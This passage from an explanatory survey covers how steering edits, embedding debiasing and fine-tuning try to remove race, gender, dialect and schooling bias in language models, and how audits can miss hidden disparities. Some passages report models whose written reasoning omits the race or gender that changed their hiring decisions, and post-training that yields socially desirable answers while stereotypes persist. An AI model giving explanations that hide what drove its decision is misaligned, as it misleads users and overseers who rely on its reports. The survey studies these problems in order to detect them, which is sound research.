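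For some tasks, though, the better edit makes the model adapt more to the user. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six open models tended to continue text in standard English even when it began in African American English. The method averages the difference in activations between the two dialects, using 7,000 tweets in both, and adds the resulting direction at four layers. The models then matched the dialect of the text more often, and the improvement was about twice that of the best of the alternatives, which included prompting and fine-tuning. This helps someone who wants a draft continued in her own voice, but it doesn't show whether a question in African American English gets as accurate an answer as one in standard English.

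### Race and gender in hiring decisions

The most thorough test of a neutralising edit varied the identity of a job applicant, not the user. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models whether to interview applicants for information technology jobs. They used 111 real résumés and changed only the name and pronouns to suggest a black or white, male or female applicant.

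Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short legal reminder to a long statement of fairness principles. These seemed to work in a simple prompt, where the four open models tested had racial gaps of less than 2 percentage points. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, locations and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page. Mistral's gap rose from 2 to 11 points. Racial gaps of 6 to 9 points also appeared in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Whenever gaps appeared, they favoured black applicants over white ones and women over men. Removing the passages about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

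Asking the commercial models to reason before deciding removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Reading the models' reasoning did not help detect the gap. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the applicant's apparent identity changed, but its explanations never mentioned race or gender.

#### The edit

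Karvonen and Marks computed their directions from a different set of prompts, short scenarios that a language model had written. At each layer, they subtracted the average activations for one group from those for the other. They divided each number in the result by its standard deviation, so that a few large activations would not dominate, and scaled the result to length 1. Then they set the component along each direction, race and gender, to its midpoint at every token and layer.

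In the realistic prompts, this edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every case and typically to below 1. It also worked when the résumés only implied the applicant's race. For this test, the researchers replaced names with membership of an alumni network, either at a historically black college (Howard or Morehouse) or at a mostly white university (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured applicants from the black colleges, and the edit, using directions learned from names, greatly reduced this preference. Deleting names could not have reduced it, because the résumés no longer contained any. This is good evidence that the edit acts on something more general than the names used to find the directions, although a college also suggests a region and a level of prestige.

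Karvonen and Marks also measured the edit's side effects. The table gives accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and the share of applicants the model would interview, before and after the edit.

| Model | MMLU | Interviewed, simple prompt | Interviewed, realistic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small (24B) | 79.9% → 79.8% | 86.9% → 85.5% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 (27B) | 75.7% → 75.2% | 95.2% → 94.9% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
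| Gemma 3 (27B) | 77.3% → 76.2% | 92.8% → 94.6% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 73.2% → 69.5% | 85.6% → 84.9% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

The edit reduced general knowledge only slightly, except in the smaller Gemma 3. Setting the components to zero instead of the midpoint left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers, perhaps because their activations are unusually large.

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in the last column mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't explain the whole 13.5-point rise in the smaller Gemma 3. Even if black applicants had led white applicants by 12 points and women had led men by the same amount, about the largest average gap in the study, raising everyone to the rate of black women would add only about 12 points to the overall average. The edit probably also made this model more lenient towards all applicants.

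### Edits aimed at the user

*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) applied removal to traits that the user only implies. GPT-4o wrote pairs of conversations on the same topics, one with cues such as slang or a cultural reference and one with neutral details. Each conversation ended with a request for five films. The researchers compared activations on the two versions to find a direction for race, gender or age, then edited it in three models with seven or eight billion parameters.

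The edit subtracts an adjustable multiple of h's component along u, giving h′ = h − α(h · u)u. Setting α = 1 removes the component. The strongest edit used α = 5, which reverses the component and quadruples its size, so a value of 2 becomes −8.

At this strength, the edit reduced the share of Qwen3's film recommendations associated with the user's apparent race by 12.8 percentage points in conversations with cues for both race and age. That is about two thirds of a film in a list of five. Editing a random direction changed almost nothing, so the effect was not just the result of disturbing the model. The edit usually changed the recommendations more than an instruction to ignore demographics did, and the instruction occasionally made them more stereotyped. MMLU accuracy fell by at most 0.6 points at α = 1 and 2.8 points at α = 5.

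The film questions have no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether steering makes answers more accurate. Yan and colleagues also caution that a cue about the user also introduces a topic, so a direction found from conversations about a Kwanzaa celebration may partly represent the holiday rather than the person who mentioned it.

*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* covers more traits, with 86 trait values such as a particular age group or intent. Editing its compressed summary of the user, a vector of 128 numbers, changed multiple-choice answers more often than editing the ordinary activations did. But a random edit had about half as large an effect, so a changed answer is often weak evidence that the model responded to the new trait.

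Steering can also badly damage accuracy. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) steered two Llama models towards general behaviours unrelated to user identity. Accuracy fell from 64% to 46% in the smaller model and from 86% to 73% in the larger one, while simple prompting did not reduce it. Karvonen and Marks lost much less accuracy with a different edit, so the loss has to be measured for each direction and strength.

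None of these experiments tested whether an edit closes the gap in correct answers when differently described users ask the same factual questions. Researchers could easily test this on an open model. They could find a schooling direction from one set of biographies, set it to the midpoint for users with new biographies, and ask the science questions that Alexei got wrong answers to. They would also need to repeat the test with an edit of the same size in a random direction, because an edit that impairs the model can narrow the gap by lowering the better score.

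### What an edit can miss or damage

Directions for different traits often overlap. Suppose the directions for schooling and for command of English have a dot product of 0.6, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means they are identical. Removing the schooling component from an activation of 10 along the English direction would lower that value to 10 × (1 − 0.6²) = 6.4, cutting the model's evidence that the user needs simple English by over a third.

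Yan and colleagues reduced this problem by first removing the part of each direction that it shared with the other trait in the conversation. Even so, the edit significantly reduced content associated with the target trait in only seven of 18 settings, and it left the other trait's content unchanged in three of those seven. In Mistral, removing gender cut gendered recommendations by 0.169 and barely affected content associated with race. In Qwen3, removing race reduced content associated with age almost as much as content associated with race.

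**An edit can also fail because it is made at too late a layer.** Van Koevering and Field could read the register of a request after the first layer. If early layers have already turned broken English into a tendency to answer briefly, a later edit to the schooling direction would leave that tendency in place. Editing only the final token also lets later layers copy the trait again from the biography's tokens. Karvonen and Marks avoided both problems by editing at every layer and token, but this gives the edit more chances to interfere with other computations.

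A direction may also change meaning during a conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* describes an edit along one direction that made a model answer "yes" to factual questions asked with no prior conversation. After a long conversation about chakras, the same edit pushed the model towards "no". A schooling direction found from short biographies would therefore need testing in long conversations too.

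The developer also has to know which traits to edit. Karvonen and Marks neutralised race and gender, with only two groups for each, so their edit would not have been designed to catch a preference based on age or disability. Traits can also combine. Little schooling lowered Claude's accuracy far more for the Iranian user than for the American. If the large drop requires both little schooling and a foreign origin, neutralising either trait might recover most of the lost accuracy. Only Anthropic can test this, because steering requires access to the model's weights.

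Finally, some requests need the information that the edit removes. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) measured this trade-off by removing features from two Gemma 2 models and recording changes in both their bias about people's professions and their ability to link names to demographic groups. An equivalent test for user identity would include requests where the trait should affect the answer. Yan and colleagues give the example of a child, who could lose suitable film recommendations along with the stereotyped ones.

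Developers could switch the edit on only for invariant requests. They would still have to judge whether the user's identity is relevant, as they do when deleting it from the question, and a mistake would have the same result. The prompt would include the age of the 47-year-old who asks about ovulation, but the model would answer as if her age were the average of two age groups.

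## Whether a remedy removes the disparity or hides it

If Alexei scores as well as the neuroscientist after a developer applies a remedy, the gap may be gone, or it may remain in something the test did not measure. Researchers encountered this problem before chatbots became common, in work on *word embeddings*. An embedding represents each word as a fixed list of numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts have similar lists.

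Embeddings learned from ordinary text also pick up stereotypes, such as a link between "nurse" and "she". Two research groups developed ways to remove these. One group removed each gender-neutral word's component along the direction from "she" to "he", much as some steering methods do with a model's activations. The other trained a new embedding that kept most of the gender information in a single number, which could then be dropped. Both groups measured bias by a word's position along the gender direction, and both methods did well on that measure.

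In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested the debiased embeddings without relying on that direction. They took the 1,000 words with the strongest original gender associations, half male and half female, and had an algorithm sort them into two clusters by similarity. The clusters matched the original associations for 92.5% of words with the first group's method and 85.6% with the second's, compared with almost 100% before debiasing. A non-linear classifier trained on 1,000 words also predicted the original associations of 4,000 others, with 88.9% accuracy for the first method and 96.5% for the second.

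A classifier could still recover gender because the methods left most similarities between words unchanged. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". Suppose "nurse" is (−3, 4) and "captain" is (3, −4), where the first number is the position along the gender direction and the second reflects other differences in how people use the words. Setting the first number to zero leaves (0, 4) and (0, −4), which a classifier can still tell apart.

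This shows that the information survived, but not that it does harm. Gonen and Goldberg warn that a program for screening résumés could use it, but they did not test one. Some of the information is also part of what the words mean. The words with the strongest female associations included "bra" and "breastfeeding", and an embedding with no trace of that link would have lost part of their meaning. Still, because the information survived, later remedies designed to improve one measure need to be checked with a different one.

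### Four possible outcomes

Equal scores for Alexei and the neuroscientist are compatible with four outcomes, each of which calls for its own test.

| Outcome | What has happened | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | The activations no longer contain the trait | Newly trained probes, including non-linear ones, do no better than simple features of the text |
| Unused | The activations contain the trait, but it does not affect the answers | Changing the estimate while keeping the prompt fixed leaves the answers the same |
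| Missed | The trait still affects the answers in a way the original test does not measure | Another format or measure reveals a gap |
| Moved | The gap has shrunk where the developer looked and grown elsewhere | Comparing other cues and tasks before and after the remedy reveals growth |

A remedy can rarely erase a user's trait while the prompt still contains the words that reveal it, because the model has to process those words.

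Testing whether a model uses a trait depends on editing the right part of the model. If editing the model's estimate of Alexei's schooling doesn't change its answers, the model may not use his schooling, or the researchers may have edited a representation that doesn't affect the answers. *The Birth of Bias* (2022) similarly argues that changing an internal representation is a viable remedy only if that representation influences the model's behaviour.

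### Retraining the final layer

A trait the model no longer uses could start to matter again after further training. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, tested this with RoBERTa, an older language model. They fine-tuned it to predict people's occupations from short biographies, so the study concerned the gender of the person described, not of the user. They trained some versions on data altered to reduce gender bias, then retrained only the final layer on the original data.

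They measured bias as a correlation across occupations. The correlation is high if the model recognises women more reliably than men in occupations where women are common, and less reliably than men where women are rare. They also measured how easily a probe could extract the person's gender from the activations; higher numbers mean easier extraction.

| Data used for fine-tuning | Ease of extracting gender | Bias before retraining | Bias after retraining |
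|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Balanced by dropping examples | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Balanced by repeating examples | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Names and gendered words removed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Dropping examples to balance women and men in each occupation more than halved the bias and seemed to be the best remedy, but most of the bias returned once the final layer was retrained. The researchers could have taken it as a warning that gender had remained almost as easy to extract as without any remedy.

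The retraining data was biased, so the final layer may have learned the bias from that data. The result shows that the activations made this easy. The bias did not return on every measure, however. On a measure that compares how trustworthy the model's predictions are for women and men, the version trained on fewer examples rose only from 1.22 to 1.32 after retraining, while the original scored 9.70 after retraining.

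Extractability is also a poor measure of bias on its own. An untrained RoBERTa network with random weights scored 5.61, higher than the model fine-tuned on the original data. The biographies contain names and pronouns, so even an untrained network passes on clues to gender. The score means little without a baseline, as Garg argued for other probes.

A developer could adapt this test to user identity by fine-tuning the repaired model on ordinary conversations and then asking the science questions again with the paired biographies. If the model's answers to Alexei became less accurate again, the remedy would have suppressed the gap only temporarily.

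### Represented expertise and reading level

Fuentes and Mueller looked for traits that affect a model's picture of the user but not its answers. GPT-5 wrote 100 work questions for each of 20 occupations, from questions an apprentice would ask to ones someone with 20 years' experience would ask. The models answered each question five times, which gave 10,000 answers for each group of users.

The researchers first checked that their expertise direction responds to relevant experience. In nearly every occupation tested, users scored higher on expertise when they stated an occupation that matched the question than when they stated an unrelated one.

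They then steered the models by adding the direction to the activations at a middle layer, which raised the reading level of the answers. Subtracting the direction lowered it. In one example, a developer asked Llama 3 what to include in a first pull request (a proposal to change shared code). Without steering, Llama went straight to advice for a developer. With the direction subtracted, it began by explaining what a pull request is.

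With steering off, the researchers changed only the user's stated demographics. The expertise scores varied with race, gender and income, but did not always follow familiar stereotypes. The smaller Gemma 2 model gave white and black users higher scores than it gave Hispanic and Asian users. The larger one gave high scores to black, Hispanic and low-income users.

Reading level varied much less. It was largely the same across race and gender, but low-income users tended to get simpler answers. Stating a relevant occupation generally reduced these differences. Fuentes and Mueller conclude that tests of behaviour underestimate the biases a model represents. On their account, the models represented income, race and gender, but only income affected how they wrote.

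The results for race and gender could also mean that reading level was the wrong measure. Half of the score comes from the Flesch–Kincaid formula:

0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59.

An answer of two sentences, each with ten words and 15 syllables, has a Flesch–Kincaid grade of 0.39 × 10 + 11.8 × 1.5 − 15.59 ≈ 6.0. If the model leaves out the second sentence, the grade is still 6.0, even if that sentence explained that the day of ovulation varies. The researchers also limited answers to 100 tokens, so they could not detect differences that would have appeared later. The model may therefore have used the trait in ways the test could not detect.

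The internal evidence also has problems. The paper's text describes differences in expertise scores by race and gender, but the caption to its main chart reports no significant differences between those groups, without specifying the measure. The scores could also vary because the demographic sentences contain different words. Measuring the same sentences along random directions would show how much of the variation is specific to expertise.

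#### Hiring under steering

In a second experiment, Fuentes and Mueller used a modified version of Karvonen and Marks's hiring test, in which names suggested each applicant's race and gender. The identity again belonged to the applicant, not the user. The table shows the percentage of applicants each model would hire.

| Model | Expertise direction subtracted | No steering | Expertise direction added |
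|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 24.8 | 49.6 | 74.6 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 52.7 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 41.2 | 95.3 | 98.9 |

A direction found from résumés that did or did not suit a job had an even larger effect on Llama. Subtracting it lowered the model's hiring rate to 2.7%. Without steering, no model's hiring rates differed significantly by race or gender.

These experiments show that a model can respond to the expertise direction, but they don't show that the model normally relies on it. In the question-answering experiment, the researchers added or subtracted five to ten times the average difference between expert and novice sentences. An applicant's name would probably cause a far smaller change. In Llama, rejected applicants had slightly higher expertise scores than accepted ones (0.17 versus 0.16), when one would expect the opposite if it hired people for their expertise.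 Llama's hiring rate also changed when the researchers used a direction for collaboration, to 100% when they added it and 85.4% when they subtracted it, so the effect isn't unique to expertise.

The hiring experiment is therefore weak evidence of hidden bias. According to the main text, the internal signals differ between demographic groups even where hiring rates don't, but the appendix shows no significant differences in expertise scores between applicants either. The margin of error on each group's hiring rate is about 4 to 9 percentage points, so the experiment could also have missed a modest gap in hiring.

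To test whether the model uses a trait, researchers should make an edit about as large as the natural difference between two users. For Alexei, that means raising his value on the schooling direction only as far as the neuroscientist's. A much larger edit would show how the model responds to a change that no biography produces.

### Inferred income and salary advice

Informal experiments from August 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 suggest that newer models can also infer a trait without applying it to every request. One simulated user mentioned Aspen and boarding school over several turns, and another mentioned double shifts and trouble heating an apartment. Both then asked the same salary question, and the experimenter waited until afterwards to ask each model to estimate the user's income.

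Gemini's estimates were roughly $800,000 to $1 million for the first user and $85,000 for the second, about a tenfold difference. Its salary advice differed by only about 2% ($147,500 and $145,000). Claude showed a similar pattern. GPT-5.6 declined to give a number but cited Aspen and boarding school as clues.

Book and travel recommendations followed the user's apparent gender more closely. A cheerful request with an emoji tended to get romances, while a blunt one tended to get science fiction and thrillers. When asked, the models labeled the writer of the cheerful request as probably a woman. Travel suggestions also emphasized safety and wellness more for users who seemed to be women.

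These experiments were small and used few wordings, so they are only suggestive. A model that estimates income when asked may not have made that estimate while giving salary advice. The right salary also depends mainly on the job, so there may have been little reason for the answer to change. The emoji could have prompted lighter books without any inference about gender. None of the requests tested factual accuracy. Still, the pattern suggests an audit that uses only salary questions could miss differences in other kinds of advice.

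### Separate ratings and direct comparisons

A remedy may work only in the format the developer trained on. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The tweets came in 2,019 pairs with the same intent, one in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) and one in standard American English. The study varied the dialect of the tweets being rated, not the user's own language.

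The models generally rated the AAVE tweets worse, and the difference tended to be larger when the tweets were shown together. For DeepSeek-V3, this raised *Cohen's d*, the average difference in ratings divided by the standard deviation of the differences, by about 52% on average. A preference too slight to change a rating on a five-point scale can still decide a direct comparison.

To reduce the bias, Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 to give both tweets in a pair the rating it had originally given the standard English one. When the model rated tweets separately, the fine-tuning reduced the effect size for half of the traits but increased it for several others. The paper gives conflicting lists of which traits improved. In side-by-side comparisons, the effect shrank for four traits and grew for eight, although most changes were small.

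An audit that used only separate ratings could therefore make the remedy look more reliable than it is. The bias in direct comparisons existed before fine-tuning, so the remedy mostly failed to remove it rather than creating it. Where this bias grew, fine-tuning may have shifted some of it from one format or trait to another. The researchers warn that matching scores may produce only "superficial alignment".

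Averages can hide differences even within one format. Suppose a model rates the AAVE tweet two points higher in one pair and two points lower in another. The average difference is zero, but the average size of the difference is two points. For this reason, Kondapally and colleagues measured both, and they report that differences between individual pairs persisted after fine-tuning.

They also compared the probabilities that models assigned to the ratings. A model might rate both tweets 4 for intelligence, but give that rating a probability of 90% for one tweet and 55% for the other. A single rating would not show this difference, but repeated sampling or a direct comparison could.

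A chatbot usually answers one user at a time, so separate ratings are closer to Alexei's situation. Side-by-side tests matter more when a model ranks students or job applicants. In tests of user identity, the equivalent change of format is to ask for a written explanation as well as a multiple-choice answer, because in Demir and colleagues' experiments forced-choice tests missed large gaps in written advice.

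### Named groups and socially desirable answers

Changing how a prompt presents identity can even reverse the apparent direction of a bias. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) gave people and 11 language models short descriptions of fictional people and situations, varying several attributes at once to estimate the effect of each. The identities again belonged to the people described, not to the users.

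In one survey, people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be, as a landlord, to invite someone to view a property. They rated trans women 0.21 points lower than men who are not trans. The base version of Llama's 70-billion-parameter model showed a similar difference of 0.18 points, but the post-trained version rated trans women 0.05 points higher.

Weeber and colleagues gave the same models two other tests, because an auditor might conclude from these results that post-training had removed the bias or slightly overcorrected it. In one part of the stereotype test BBQ, the questions don't contain enough information to choose a person. A score of zero means no preference for the stereotyped answer, and a positive score means the model favours it. Every post-trained model had a positive overall score, between 3.7 and 11.9. The post-trained Mistral model scored 15.5 for stereotypes about gender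 identity, even though it favoured trans women over men as tenants by 0.15 points.

In the other test, BOLD, the models continued sentences from Wikipedia. Their continuations about African Americans were more toxic than those about European Americans, although they scored as more positive on a separate measure of sentiment.

Weeber and colleagues suggest that words such as "trans" trigger socially desirable responses that models learned in post-training. This is plausible for Llama, whose preference reversed, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral's base model already favoured trans women by 0.17 points before any post-training. BBQ's answers also correspond to particular social groups, so avoiding explicit descriptions can't fully account for the different results. The researchers did not test the idea by examining the models' activations or training a model themselves.

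Post-training also did not consistently reduce bias on BBQ. The overall score fell in both pairs of Qwen models, rose in Mistral and the smaller Llama, and stayed at 6.1 in the larger Llama. Some base models may have scored close to zero because they answered inconsistently rather than because they lacked stereotypes.

A remedy for disparities linked to user identity could have the same weakness if its training examples always name the trait. The model might learn to be careful when a user writes "I have little schooling", but still give a less thorough answer to someone whose spelling suggests it. Developers should test stated and implied cues separately. They should also check whether the remedy has begun to favour one group, which an auditor looking only for worse treatment of disadvantaged users would miss.

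### When the gap moves

A gap that remains after a remedy may have been just as large before, or it may have grown as another gap shrank, and only a measurement from before the remedy can show which. Suppose Alexei's biography originally lowers the model's accuracy by 25 points, and his broken English alone lowers it by 10. After training on biographies, the biography lowers accuracy by only 1 point. If his broken English still lowers it by 10 points, the remedy did not affect that cue. If it now lowers accuracy by 16, part of the gap has moved from the biography to the broken English. Gaps that a remedy doesn't target do sometimes grow, as the gap between ratings for self-described teachers and coaches did in most of Nam and Demszky's models.

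Edits to a model's activations can also have different effects on different tasks. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* used a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that breaks activations into many features, each active for only some inputs, to switch off selected features in a Gemma 2 model. In one case, switching off features linked to gender and names made the model's guesses about the gender of people in various professions 6% less skewed, while its accuracy at recognising gender from names rose slightly, by 0.75%. But switching off the features with the most influence on its guesses about education increased overall bias. Switching off features that correlated with education levels worked better for that task.

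*Bias after Prompting* (2025) compared several debiasing prompts and found that none consistently stopped existing biases from persisting in the models it tested. Developers who change models therefore need to retest a prompt that worked on the old one.

No audit can cover every cue and task, so a sensible one would include cues that often occur with the targeted trait, such as spelling, place and topic, and tasks where a worse answer would do serious harm. The developer should keep some of these cues and tasks out of the training data and not use them to choose settings. Otherwise, the remedy may reduce mainly the disparity that the audit measures, just as early debiasing methods reduced mainly the bias measured along the gender direction.

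### Is an unused trait a defect?

The main argument for treating it as a defect is that an internal association with no effect today could matter later, because developers keep training their models and adding features such as memory. The retrained RoBERTa models are an example. Fuentes and Mueller also cite research in which further fine-tuning or adversarial prompts brought out behaviour that earlier training had suppressed. A new prompt can be enough. When Karvonen and Marks added realistic details about an employer, racial gaps appeared in hiring decisions.

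But a model needs some knowledge of its user. It can't give a 47-year-old suitable advice about ovulation without using her age, and it can't understand Alexei's broken English without processing the features that make it unusual. Orgad and colleagues, whose experiment shows how bias can return, also consider an internal bias only theoretically harmful without evidence that it affects a real task. The results for names and professions in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* suggest that a model can recognise a group while relying less on stereotypes about it.

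It seems acceptable for a model to represent a user's traits, but an unjustified link from a trait to competence deserves attention even before it affects an answer. For example, knowing that a user is 47 can improve an answer. Inferring that she knows less about her job because her income is low is unsupported, and no request whose answer depends on the user needs that inference. Fuentes and Mueller draw a similar line, treating occupation, education and the difference between adults and children as relevant to expertise, but race, gender and income as irrelevant.

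Developers could try to break such a link by training the model to give the same expertise score to users who differ only in income. They would then face Gonen and Goldberg's problem again, because the model could give equal scores while keeping the association elsewhere in its activations. They would need new probes and tests of the model's answers to find out whether the association remained.

Alexei's schooling is a harder case because it is some evidence of which explanations he can follow. Researchers could check whether it affects only the wording of his answer by changing the model's estimate of his schooling without changing his message. The sentences might become simpler or more technical, but every version should still give day 14 and mention that the day varies.
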